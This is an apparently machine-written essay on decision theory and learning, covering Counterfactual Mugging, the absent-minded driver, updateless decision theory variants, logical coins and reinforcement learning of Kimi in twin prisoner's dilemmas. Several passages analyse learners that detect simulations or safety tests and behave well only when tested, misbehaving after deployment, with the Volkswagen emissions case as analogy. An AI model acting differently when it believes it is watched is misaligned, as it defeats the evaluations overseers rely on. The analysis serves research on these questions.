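The estimate is right on average but very noisy. A version that pays 45% of the time earns $2,227.50 per round on average, and one that pays 55% of the time earns $2,722.50, a gap of $495. But a single round can bring $10,000 or nothing, so the standard deviations are about $4,190 and $4,480. After about 614 rounds each, the gap is twice its standard error, and the better version comes out ahead about 98% of the time. If Omega instead paid exactly 10,000*q* dollars after every heads, 210 rounds each would be enough. Smaller differences take more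 rounds to detect, and telling 49% from 51% takes about 15,400 each under the original rule. The misleading signal has no such noise, because after tails paying always loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. A learner that looks only at acts therefore needs to try each one only once.

An evolution strategy can learn even when individual comparisons are unreliable, because many small noisy steps still add up to movement in the right direction. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) found that such methods rivalled standard reinforcement learning on the benchmarks of the time, including Atari games, and worked well with sparse rewards. Such learners are therefore practical, at least for problems of that size.

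It learns to pay only if Omega reads the altered versions. Suppose Omega scans the policy before the program alters it, and bases all its forecasts on that scan. Both altered versions then receive the same money after heads, and the one that pays more often loses more after tails. The estimated slope is −50 again, for the same reason that an evolved creature gains nothing by paying a predictor that studied only its ancestors. REINFORCE fails because it varies the acts, but Omega responds to the policy that produces them. The heads payoff can reinforce paying only if the learner varies the same thing that Omega examines.

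### When the prediction is itself a step

Omega might predict the agent by running it. After heads, it starts a copy of the agent's program, shows the copy the request for $100, and hands over $10,000 if the copy pays. The copy pays with probability *q*, so the agent earns exactly the same amounts with the same probabilities as before. But suppose that the training program records the copy's act as a step in the heads round, followed by the reward. REINFORCE now has an act to credit:

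0.5 × *q* × 10,000 × 1/*q* − 0.5 × *q* × 100 × 1/*q* = 5,000 − 50 = 4,950

A value-based learner also learns to pay. Like a CDT agent that cannot tell whether it is a simulation, it faces simulated and real requests equally often, so paying is worth $4,950 on average and refusing is worth nothing. This is consistent with the theorem that such learners settle only on ratifiable policies, because the reward now depends on an act in the learner's record rather than on its policy itself.

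Whether training rewards paying depends on whether the predictor's simulated runs are in the agent's training data. In *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study environments that can simulate an agent and respond to what it would do. They argue that an agent needs self-reflection to do well on average across many such environments, and propose using a battery of them to measure that ability. Counterfactual Mugging would fit their framework. If a standard policy-gradient learner received only the money and no record of the simulations, it would still estimate −50. Bell and colleagues point out that even a predictor with the agent's source code may be unable to read off exact probabilities, but can always estimate them by sampling. Running the agent is therefore a natural way to predict it, but a predictor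 has no reason to add those runs to the agent's training data.

The learner must also be unable to tell a simulated request from a real one. If it can, it will learn separate probabilities of paying in simulations (*s*) and in reality (*q*), and its average reward will be 5,000*s* − 50*q*. The best policy is then to pay in every simulation and never in reality, which earns an average of $5,000 a round and makes Omega's forecast wrong every time. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a real case, in which software in some diesel cars detected emissions tests.

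### The absent-minded driver

With one simulated run, the agent has not forgotten anything. It only lacks information about where it is. Forgetting becomes important when the same situation can arise several times in one episode, as in a puzzle that the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. A driver must pass two identical junctions and cannot remember, at either, whether there was one before. Suppose that turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If the driver carries on with probability *c* at each junction, the plan is worth

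4*c*(1 − *c*) + *c*² = 4*c* − 3*c*²

The best plan is to carry on two thirds of the time, which is worth 4/3.

A driver who reconsiders at a junction needs to know how likely it is to be the first. One rule, called *generalized thirding* after the answer it gives in a related puzzle, makes the probability of being at each junction proportional to how often the plan leads there. With *c* at two thirds, the driver always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A CDT driver then treats the choice at this junction as having no effect on the choice at the other. Carrying on is worth 2 at the first junction, given the plan for the second, and 1 at the second, for an average of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. Turning off is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, for an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Since the two options are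 worth the same, a CDT driver has no reason to depart from the best advance plan.

In every problem of this form, if a policy is best in advance, an agent that follows CDT and locates itself by generalized thirding has no reason to deviate from it. So if every prediction is a run of the agent, and the agent cannot tell these runs from reality, every policy that UDT recommends is also compatible with CDT.

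*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows that the slope of a policy's value with respect to the probability of an act equals how often the policy reaches the situation where the act is available, multiplied by the value CDT gives the act there. In the simulated mugging, a request comes once per round and CDT values paying at $4,950, which gives the slope of 4,950 that REINFORCE found. The policies CDT endorses are therefore exactly those at which a learner following the true slope can come to rest. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends this to games with several players, where each player's strategy must be such a resting point given the others' strategies.

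CDT can also endorse bad policies. If the driver instead gets 1 for turning off at the first junction, 0 for turning off at the second and 2 for driving past both, the best policy is always to drive on, which earns 2. But a driver who always turns off gains nothing by driving on once, because they would then turn off at the second junction and get 0. A policy of driving on with probability *c* at each junction is worth 1 − *c* + 2*c*². This falls as *c* rises from 0 to 1/4, so a learner that starts with *c* below 1/4 will end up always turning off.

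The same trap appears in Counterfactual Mugging if, after heads, Omega runs the agent ten times and rewards it only if it pays every time. A policy of paying with probability *q* is then worth 5,000*q*¹⁰ − 50*q*. Always paying still earns $4,950 on average, but the slope is negative until *q* reaches about 0.46. A learner that starts by paying 40% of the time will therefore learn to refuse, even if its training data include every simulated act. An evolution strategy that makes small changes will do the same, because it follows the true slope. If Omega ran the agent only twice, this would happen only to learners that started by paying less than 0.5% of the time.

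How often learners fall into such traps is partly an empirical question. The 2026 study by Tewolde and colleagues ran several optimisation methods on 61 problems with imperfect recall, some of which model safety tests in simulation. In one example, an agent earns 10 for misbehaving after deployment and 1 for behaving well. The tester may first run up to two tests, and the agent gets nothing if it misbehaves in a test. If the tester runs each test with probability 4/5, always misbehaving earns 2 on average and always behaving well earns 1. The best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which earns about 2.4. The agent gives up some reward after deployment because it cannot tell deployment from a test, much as a payer gives up $100. But a learner that started by misbehaving more than 98% of the time would settle on always misbehaving.

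In the main results, the slope-following methods reached the best possible value wherever a slower method had established it. The researchers also constructed a problem in which all the slope-following methods stop at a policy arbitrarily worse than the best. The methods calculated slopes from a complete description of each problem, so the results show where following the true slope leads, but not whether a learner could estimate that slope from its own rewards.

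### Crediting the whole episode

In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Stephen Casper proposes a simpler way to train updateless agents. Standard methods judge an act by the rewards that come after it, which he says leads to updating. He claims that a policy-gradient method would learn a form of updateless behaviour if it credited each act with the reward from the whole episode, including rewards that came before the act, because it would then optimise the policy as a whole.

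Parfit's hitchhiker is a good test, because the rescue comes before the payment. Let the rescue be worth $1,000,000 and the payment be $1,000. Suppose that the driver knows the probability *q* that the agent will pay in the city, and rescues it with that probability. In the city, an agent that pays has earned $999,000 over the whole episode and one that refuses has earned $1,000,000. Multiplying each total by its score and averaging gives

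*q* × 999,000 × 1/*q* − (1 − *q*) × 1,000,000 × 1/(1 − *q*) = −1,000

Crediting only the later rewards also gives −1,000. The rescue adds the same amount to the totals for paying and refusing, so it cancels out and the agent learns to refuse. Leaving out earlier rewards is a standard way to reduce noise, which Shen lists as "temporal structure" next to baselines. It usually does no harm because the act an agent happens to draw gives no information about rewards it has already received.

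Casper's claim does hold if the driver can foresee the act itself, for example by reading the random number that the program will use. The agent then reaches the city only when it is going to pay. Whole-episode credit gives 999,000 × 1/*q* on a fraction *q* of occasions, an average of +999,000, which is the true slope. Credit for later rewards alone still gives −1,000. With this kind of predictor, whether the agent learns to pay the driver depends on the credit rule.

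In Counterfactual Mugging, whole-episode credit makes no difference if each round is a separate episode, because the agent doesn't act in a heads round. Combining rounds into one episode doesn't help if Omega reads the agent's probability of paying, *q*. Suppose an episode contains one heads round and one tails round. The heads round brings an average of 10,000*q* dollars whether the agent pays or refuses in the tails round, so the estimated advantage of paying is (10,000*q* − 100) − 10,000*q* = −100 dollars per episode, or −50 per round.

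However, the rule would add a lot of noise. At *q* = 0.5, it takes about 79,000 of these two-round episodes before the average of −100 is twice its standard error. In a shorter run, the learner might drift towards paying because it happened to receive $10,000 in several episodes where it also paid. It might equally drift towards refusing, so a few trained agents that pay would not show that the rule rewards paying.

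If Omega based the heads payment on what the agent actually does in the episode's tails round, whole-episode credit would give +4,950 per round. But the agent would then benefit from its payment in the same episode, which is closer to the hitchhiker's situation than to Nesov's problem.

Like Oesterheld, Casper expects a learner that sees only the results of its own acts to move towards EDT. If it also sees what other acts would have earned, he expects it to move towards CDT. After tails, this extra information would show only that refusing saves $100, so both learners refuse Omega. To learn to pay, a learner would need to know how much its policy would have earned if the coin had landed heads.

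### Infra-Bayesian learners

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses cannot represent the whole world, gives agents a way to keep that information. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a hypothesis consists of a weighted probability distribution over histories plus a fixed number, the *offset*. When an observation rules out some histories, an ordinary Bayesian agent discards them, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent adds their expected value to the offset and keeps the remaining histories at their original weight.

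In Counterfactual Mugging, this rule preserves the calculation from before the toss. After tails, the offset for the policy of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 = $5,000, and the policy's value is $5,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. The offset and value of refusing are both zero. The agent therefore pays, even though it has taken into account that the coin landed tails.

A later step in the update could undo paying's advantage. In that step, the agent rescales its hypotheses so that a constant reward of 0 has a value of 0 and a constant reward of 1 has a value of 1. If it rescales both policies by the same amounts, paying still has the higher value. If it rescales each policy separately, it subtracts the $5,000 and doubles what is left, which returns the values to −$100 and $0. An implementation for Counterfactual Mugging would therefore have to compare the policies on a common scale.

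The experiments don't show which would happen, because they only cover problems in which the agent observes nothing before acting in a round. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's probability of taking one box and has accuracy *α*. Taking one box is the better policy if *α* is above 0.55. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the best policy at each accuracy tested, and also did so in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

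The agent did better than a value-based learner does against a predictor that reads probabilities, but it had much more help. The researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and it calculated the value of each policy on a list. They acknowledge that it had nothing to learn in this problem. Any program that averaged the payoffs for each policy would have made the same choices, so the result supports comparing whole policies more than it supports infra-Bayesianism.

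The infra-Bayesian agent did learn in another experiment, where it chose between two levers, one of which gave a reward more often. In risky worlds, that lever also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best policy was 9.6, compared with about 610 for a Bayesian agent that expected only 1% of worlds to be risky. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior. The infra-Bayesian agent does worse in safe worlds because it always plans for the worst case it considers possible.

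The same caution could stop the agent from paying Omega. The agent may be unable to rule out that the stranger asking for $100 is a fraud who never gives anyone $10,000. If the stranger is a fraud, the policy of paying is worth −$50 before the toss, while refusing is never worth less than zero. An agent that compares worst cases will therefore refuse, however unlikely the fraud is. It will pay only if Omega is reliable enough to make paying worthwhile under every hypothesis the agent starts with.

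Except where noted, the table gives each learner's result when every round has a new coin and Omega rewards the agent after heads with probability *q*.

| Learner | Signal about paying | What it learns to do |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based, keeps exploring | −$100 for paying, $0 for refusing | Refuse |
| REINFORCE | Slope of −50 | Refuse |
| REINFORCE with whole-episode credit | Slope of −50, with much more noise if episodes combine rounds | Refuse, given enough training |
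| Evolution strategy, Omega reads each altered policy | Slope of +4,950 | Pay |
| Evolution strategy, Omega reads only the unaltered policy | Slope of −50 | Refuse |
| REINFORCE or value-based, with Omega's single run on record and indistinguishable from reality | +4,950 | Pay |
| The same learners, able to recognise the simulation | +5,000 for paying in simulation, −50 for paying in reality | Pay only in simulation |
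| Infra-Bayesian agent that knows the rules and compares policies on one scale | $4,950 for the policy of paying, $0 for refusing | Pay, by calculation; no experiment has tested it |

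## One-shot, repeated and same-coin muggings

Most of these learners meet Omega many times, with a new coin each time, but Nesov's problem describes a single meeting. Researchers disagree about whether results for repeated games are relevant to the single case, and the answer depends partly on the kind of repetition.

### A single mugging

Chris Leong, who writes about decision theory on LessWrong, argued in a long exchange with Demski that the one-shot case is especially difficult. Leong agrees that an agent should commit to paying in muggings it may face later. But he finds it hard to justify paying in a mugging that is already under way if the agent made no commitment. He thinks that once the agent knows the coin landed tails, it is irrelevant that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads.

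Leong contrasts the case with Newcomb's problem. An agent that takes one box, as though it had committed itself to do so, finds the money there, whereas an agent that pays Omega only ends up $100 poorer. Replying that payers do better on average doesn't help, because that average includes the heads branch, and the dispute is about whether to count that branch. Leong also considers a version with higher stakes, in which Omega demands the agent's hand, and the disposition to give it up would have saved the agent's life if the coin had landed heads. Someone who never agreed to this bargain would want a strong reason to honour it.

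Demski asks how the agent came to be in this position. To recognise a Counterfactual Mugging, it must already believe that the coin was fair and that Omega is honest and good at prediction. Demski says that an agent with no chance to learn anything could do anything, and neither paying nor refusing would be a mistake. He would accept an agent that refused a few muggings before working out how to handle them, but not one that refused forever. Leong replies that if there is only one mugging, this sounds like admitting that refusing is reasonable.

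Leong also pointed out that an agent can learn about Omega without playing, by watching others or hearing from a reliable witness. Demski accepts this, but expects such an agent to generalise from similar problems it has met, so that its choice in the single case would still reflect some kind of repetition. That seems right for trained agents, because a reinforcement learner that meets Omega once has no separate response for unique events. It responds the way past rewards trained it to respond to similar requests. This doesn't settle whether paying is rational, but it means we can't use a one-shot case to test what a learning process produces unless we know which earlier problems the learner faced.

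Leong's own reason to pay comes from a symmetrical game, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, which he and the user Cousin_it proposed independently, according to LessWrong. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
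| Never pay | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 |

An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 ahead of one that never pays, even if it cares only about the branch it is in. This is an all-upside case, so someone could pay here and still refuse in Nesov's problem. The last two rows weaken the argument further. After heads, the agent would do best to be the kind that pays only after tails. Omega's prize depends on how the agent would have responded to tails, so refusing after heads still saves it $100, and an agent that updates has the same reason to refuse as before.

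### A new coin each time

Suppose that Omega comes every week, tosses a new coin, and bases its forecast on the agent's policy. A payer can now both lose and win money within one lifetime. After ten weeks, a payer is worse off than a refuser only if all ten tosses landed tails, which has a probability of one in 1,024. Over the whole series, an agent can therefore have reason to pay without caring about a branch that never happened.

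A CDT agent that has not rewritten itself still refuses every time. Paying this week cannot change how the coin landed, and Omega will read the agent's policy next week whatever it does now. Value-based learners also come to refuse through trial and error, while some methods that compare whole policies learn to pay.

An EDT agent that is unsure of its own policy may reason differently. Paying today is evidence that it is the kind of agent that pays, and so that it will receive money after heads in later weeks. With one more week to come, paying is worthwhile if it raises the agent's estimate of the probability that it is a payer by more than about two percentage points. This reason to pay doesn't apply in a single mugging, because there are no later weeks.

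### An Omega that keeps a record

Omega might instead base the reward on the agent's past behavior. After heads, it pays $10,000 if the agent paid the last time Omega asked, and nothing otherwise. Paying now causes the later rewards, so even a CDT agent has a reason to pay.

Let *d* be the agent's *discount factor*, the present value of a dollar that it will receive one round later. A payment earns rewards until Omega next asks for money. The next round brings a reward if the coin lands heads, which has a probability of 1/2. The round after that brings another if both tosses land heads, which has a probability of 1/4, and so on. The payment is worthwhile if

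10,000 × (*d*/2 + *d*²/4 + *d*³/8 + …) = 10,000 × *d*/(2 − *d*) > 100

This holds whenever *d* is above about 0.02. An agent that values next round's dollar at 50 cents expects $3,333 from a payment of $100, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 expects about $9,800. Unless it gives almost no weight to future rewards, a value-based learner that can see its record also learns to pay, because the record is part of its current state and the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process.

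Such an agent pays to build a reputation. Paying has no later effects in Nesov's problem, so this motive doesn't apply there. Seeing the agent pay hundreds of times would therefore be no evidence that it would pay in Nesov's problem.

### The last request

If Omega goes only by the record, the last round is a poor test of an agent's motives. No later reward depends on the last payment, so an agent that knows the request is the last has no reason to pay, and even an updateless agent refuses. Earlier payments still make sense, because Omega doesn't consider what the agent plans to do at the end. With one more round to come, a payment is worth 5,000*d*, so a CDT agent pays if *d* is above 0.02.

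The test works better if Omega uses the record only as evidence for a forecast. Omega then foresees that a CDT agent will refuse in the last round, and pays it nothing in that round whatever its record. The agent therefore gains nothing by paying in the second-to-last round, so it refuses then too. Omega also foresees this, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An updateless agent pays every time, including the last, and averages $4,950 a round.

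In practice, agents rarely know which request is the last. If each round has a probability *s* of leading to another, *s* affects the calculation in the same way as *d*. A CDT agent that doesn't discount the future will pay a record-keeping Omega if the chance of another round is at least 2%.

A learner trained on ten-round games will refuse the tenth request if it can see the round number. If it can't, it will pay in that round as in the others. That final payment would look updateless, but the learner would be paying only because it couldn't tell the last round from the rest.

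### The same coin every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a mugging in which Omega returns after a week, asks for another $100, and explains that it is still using the first coin toss. It will come back every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay.

An agent that follows UDT pays every week for ever. Before the toss, each weekly payment has an expected value of $4,950, less any discount for delay, so if the first is worth making, so are the rest. After ten years the agent has paid $52,000, although it has known since the first visit that it would get nothing back. Demski expects many readers who would pay for the first few weeks to feel foolish by the hundredth.

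But one commenter pointed out that the agent learns nothing new about the coin between the first week and the hundredth. Anyone who would stop paying at week 100 needs to explain why they didn't refuse in week 1. Another commenter compared the case to a single mugging in which Omega asks for regular payments instead of a lump sum. Demski later said that the example mainly persuades people who already share his intuition.

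If the coin lands tails, every payment loses money and no other week makes up for it, so an agent that learns from its own rewards will stop paying, even if it compares whole policies. If the coin lands heads, a learner that compares whole policies would become disposed to pay, but Omega would never ask it to.

### Updatelessness and learning

Demski's broader complaint is that UDT handles a problem well only if someone has chosen a prior to suit it. A realistic agent would start with a prior over a vast range of possible worlds and would have to learn which one it was in. Suppose that one of these is Lizard World, whose inhabitants value updating for its own sake and reward any agent whose policy is to refuse to pay Omega on Earth. If the prior gives Lizard World a probability of one half, an agent that follows UDT refuses on Earth whenever the lizards' reward is above $4,950. If the probability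 is one in a million, a reward of about $5 billion is enough. Even decades of evidence that it lives on Earth would not reduce the weight the agent gives to Lizard World.

Commenters replied that agents which update have a similar problem. One might never eat apples because its prior gives a high probability to a god who will reward it after death for abstaining. Demski answered that updateless agents face both this problem and the lizards, and that he expects the lizards to be harder to deal with. Another commenter argued that worlds which reward an act may be cancelled out by worlds which punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the danger, but he still thinks an updateless agent with a broad prior would often respond more to imaginary possibilities than to what it knows about its own world.

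He proposes two conditions for a learning agent. Let *P*₀ be its prior, and let *P*ₙ be the beliefs it would have if it updated on everything it had observed by time *n*. *Learning-UDT* requires that for every *n* there is some time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to *P*ₙ. No agent can satisfy this when every week's mugging uses the same coin, since paying is best according to *P*₀ and refusing is best according to the beliefs it would have after the first mugging. Learning-UDT is therefore possible only in worlds where such conflicts eventually end.

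Under *Eventual Learning*, an agent at time *t* follows UDT with *P*_f(t) as its prior, where *f*(*t*) lags behind the present but grows without limit. Suppose *f*(*t*) is half of *t* and Omega first visits in week 100. The agent pays until week 200, when its prior begins to include the result of the toss. By then it has made 100 payments and lost $10,000. If *f*(*t*) were the square root of *t*, the agent would keep paying until week 10,000, almost two centuries later.

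If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the same agent never stops paying. Its prior doesn't yet include the latest toss, but it has learned from older observations that Omega can be trusted. Eventual Learning therefore lets an agent treat a new coin differently from an old one, which UDT with a fixed prior doesn't do. But the definition also allows *f*(*t*) to equal *t*, so that the agent updates on everything immediately, and the definition gives no reason to prefer any particular delay. Demski uses the condition to show what UDT lacks, and does not claim that every rational agent must meet it.

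### Open-minded updatelessness and its critics

LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes the general aim as letting an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on evidence. In the original version, which Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author published in 2023, an agent may revise its prior when it becomes aware of new possibilities or reconsiders how one should choose a prior.

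One objection is that an agent that plans to stop paying is inconsistent, because in the first week it would prefer its later self to keep paying and so has a motive to bind itself. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no proof that a UDT agent would leave itself unchanged, and that an agent with a very broad prior might well rewrite itself out of ignorance. In 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT.

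One commenter doubts that such results would hold in general, because an agent's early and late decisions may correlate with different things. For example, a person might decide whether to program an AI to take some action, and the AI might decide whether to take it a thousand years later, using a computer the size of Jupiter. The person's choice probably correlates more with what other people do, and the AI's with what other superintelligences do. The person might then not want the AI to act on correlations that the person doesn't share. Demski thinks a theorem could exclude such cases by assuming that both decisions have the same correlations, though he admits this is a big assumption.

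Other critics say no general rule can tell an agent which updates are safe. Whatever it decides to learn from, someone could have arranged to punish it for doing so. Demski answers that an agent can pay some of the time and so keep part of the benefit of each approach. The critics reply that it still has to choose one approach whenever Omega asks. A review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* compares this to the problem of irreversible mistakes. An agent that relies on its prior to avoid them will miss some opportunities it could discover only by taking the risk.

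Demski also considers treating the branches as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500, Omega will visit five times on the basis of a single coin toss, and the agent wants to maximise the product of its final wealth in the two branches. Maximising this product is the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems in which both parties end up with nothing if they fail to agree.

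| Payments | Wealth after heads | Wealth after tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best policy is to pay twice and then refuse. But it is unclear why the agent in the tails branch would accept this bargain, since it only loses. Demski admits this and imagines the payments as part of some larger agreement.

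His *Geometric UDT* (2025) gives a more definite proposal. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses, works out its expected utility under each if it simply updated, and looks for the policy that maximises the product of the gains over those baselines. In Demski's example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies, and will soon find out which. Making rainbows is worth 100 if people value them, while making puppies is worth only 90 if people value those, because puppies are harder to make. If utility under each hypothesis depends only on what the AI makes in the world where that hypothesis is true, the best policy is to find out what people value and make that, for an average of 95.

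Now suppose the value under each hypothesis also includes what the AI would have made in the other world. Always making rainbows averages 100, so an AI that follows UDT will make them even after learning that people value puppies. Under Demski's proposal it won't, because the puppy hypothesis would get nothing instead of its fallback of 90. One commenter thought rainbows were the right answer, since people who had such preferences would be happy to have the option that is easier to make everywhere. Demski agrees if the even odds describe what people value, but not if they describe uncertainty about what people truly value. He also acknowledges that the method fails when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, since no policy can be an improvement under both.

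It isn't clear whether this proposal would make an agent pay Omega, because the answer depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails count as separate hypotheses, paying gains $10,000 under heads and loses $100 under tails. The product of the two is negative, so the agent refuses. If a single hypothesis covers both outcomes of a fair coin, paying raises the expected value under that hypothesis by $4,950, so the agent pays.

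### Coins that are mathematical facts

Omega can also use a digit of pi as its coin. If the millionth digit is even, it asks for $100. If the digit is odd, it pays $10,000 to an agent that would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit can give each possibility a probability of one half, so the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950, as before.

An agent with enough computing time can work out the digit, but no amount of thought will tell it how an ordinary coin landed. If it finds that the digit is even and only then chooses a policy, it will refuse to pay. If the digit is odd, Omega may judge that the agent would have refused after calculating an even one. In that case, an agent that calculates first averages nothing, while one that chooses its policy without knowing the digit averages $4,950.

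*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* applies this to an AI that must write a program to play the game on its behalf. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will have time to. Writing a program that pays amounts to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so the AI should write one. The awkward result is that the program pays even though, when Omega asks for the money, the answer may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 account of discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that an agent too weak to calculate the coin should pay, and contrasts it with a smarter agent. An agent that keeps learning may start as the weaker kind and later become the smarter kind.

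Some commenters doubt that the problem is well defined. If the digit is odd, an agent that checks it will find it odd, so it is hard to say what the agent would do if it found it even. Omega might alter a copy of the agent so that its routine for calculating the digit returns "even", then watch what the copy does. This is easy if the agent has only one such routine, much harder if it can calculate pi in many ways, and harder still if the "coin" is whether 1 is an even number.

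An agent that expected this tampering could exploit it. Suppose it also calculates the digit by a method that Omega overlooks, and pays only if the two answers disagree. If the digit is odd, the altered copy notices the disagreement and pays, so the real agent wins $10,000. If the digit is even, the real agent's answers agree and it refuses. The real agent averages $5,000 and never pays. An agent without the second method would win nothing by following the same rule, so the reward depends on how each agent does its arithmetic. Some researchers conclude that such a game is unfair.

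Another suggestion is that Omega should compare proof lengths. Anything follows from a false assumption, so if the digit is odd, one can prove both that the agent would pay if it were even and that the agent would refuse. Omega could go by the shorter proof, but this gives sensible answers only if the digit is harder to work out than the agent's behaviour.

Omega can avoid impossible worlds if nobody, including Omega, can calculate the digit at first. Omega estimates the probability that the agent will pay if the digit is even, and gives the agent that same probability of receiving $10,000 if the digit is odd. Later, everyone can calculate the digit. The best policy is still to pay, and an agent that knows the digit is even still has a reason to refuse, so the conflict doesn't depend on Omega altering anyone's arithmetic.

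### Choosing a policy before thinking further

Demski describes one way to handle such coins in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). His agent uses a *logical inductor*, a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. Suppose the agent can run the inductor for *n* steps before it must act. After a much smaller number of steps, *f*(*n*), it uses the inductor's current probabilities to choose a policy. The policy takes the later, better probabilities as input and returns an act. If *f*(*n*) is the base-2 logarithm of *n* and *n* is a million, the agent chooses its policy after about 20 steps but has the results of all million steps when it acts.

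The agent can therefore still use what it learns later. A good early policy is to calculate the digit before taking an ordinary bet on it, and to pay Omega regardless of the result. Demski argues that as *n* grows, the agent settles on paying Omega as long as the digit is too hard to calculate in the first *f*(*n*) steps. If the digit can be calculated in those steps, the agent already knows it when it chooses, and refuses to pay if the digit is even.

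If *f* grows more slowly, the agent is updateless about more digits, but it chooses with cruder beliefs and takes longer to reach sensible policies. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on which *f* to use. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide then what to do about them. Demski replied that the agent's first beliefs would be too poor to recognise one. Richard Ngo suggested using an even earlier stage of the inductor to decide how to choose the policy. Martín Soto answered that extra stages give some protection but leave the same trade-off, because the beliefs at the earliest stage may still be too poor to choose well.

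Knowing more before choosing can help, depending on how Omega makes its forecast. Suppose Omega pays $2 after a 1 and asks for $1 after a 0, and the agent can first see a hint that matches the result three times out of four. An agent that always pays averages 50 cents a game. Now consider an agent that pays only when the hint is 1. If Omega keeps the hint the same when it considers what the agent would have done after a 0, this agent averages 62.5 cents. If Omega supposes that the hint would usually have been different too, the agent averages only 12.5 cents. Before choosing a policy, an agent should therefore learn whatever Omega holds fixed, but it may not know what that is.

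Choosing a policy early may also fail for reasons unrelated to timing. In the Troll Bridge problem, crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 5, but a troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses as a random experiment. Demski sketches a proof that the agent eventually concludes that crossing is always bad, however slowly *f* grows. He had not checked the proof in detail, and Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, doubted it.

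The agent also keeps its early policy even after learning enough to find a better one, unless that policy already provides for a change. Demski would prefer a method that respects people's intuitions about which information an agent should ignore. An agent that ignores too much may hand control to beings that people don't believe exist. If it ignores too little, it may miss chances to cooperate with agents elsewhere.

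## What training does to language models' decision theory

A learner that meets Omega for the first time has been trained only on other problems, so its response depends on how far the dispositions it learned there generalize. This is easier to study in large language models, because an experimenter can train a model on one kind of choice, observe what it does in other cases, and ask it which decision theory is correct.

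In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reported the results of rewarding Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI, for the points it won in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. After this training, Kimi endorsed causal decision theory (CDT) more often, even when asked about decision theory in general.

### How the training rewarded defection

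In each game, Kimi plays another instance of itself with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same prompt. The table shows Kimi's points.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi cooperates | +1 | −1 |
| Kimi defects | +2 | 0 |

To cooperate is to give up one point so that the copy gains two.

The researchers wrote 32 versions of the game. In one, two market vendors each decide whether to hold their price or slash it. In another, both instances write a haiku, and the score depends on whether each poem mentions a river. None of the prompts contained words like "prisoner", "twin" or "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. In half of the versions, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2.

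At every step of training, Kimi wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each answer included its reasoning and its choice. The training program graded each answer by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15. It then made answers graded above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. This is a policy-gradient method with the group's average as its baseline. The researchers stopped after 70 steps, when training had converged and Kimi had written 35,840 answers.

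Suppose that 12 of the 16 answers to a prompt cooperate and that the payoffs are those in the table. Each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors, while each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors. Their grades are

cooperator: (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 ≈ 0.47

defector: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6

The group's average grade is 0.75, so cooperators score 0.28 below average and defectors 0.85 above it, and training makes defection more likely. With these payoffs, defectors score about 1.13 more than cooperators in any mixed group, so training keeps favoring defection until no answers cooperate. The average grade equals the share of answers that cooperate, so training drives it towards 0, although it would be 1 if every answer cooperated.

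Some readers thought a training method that lowers the average reward must be broken. Others replied that the method improves Kimi's results against a fixed opponent, and that the average falls only because the opponent changes too. Value-based learners ended up taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

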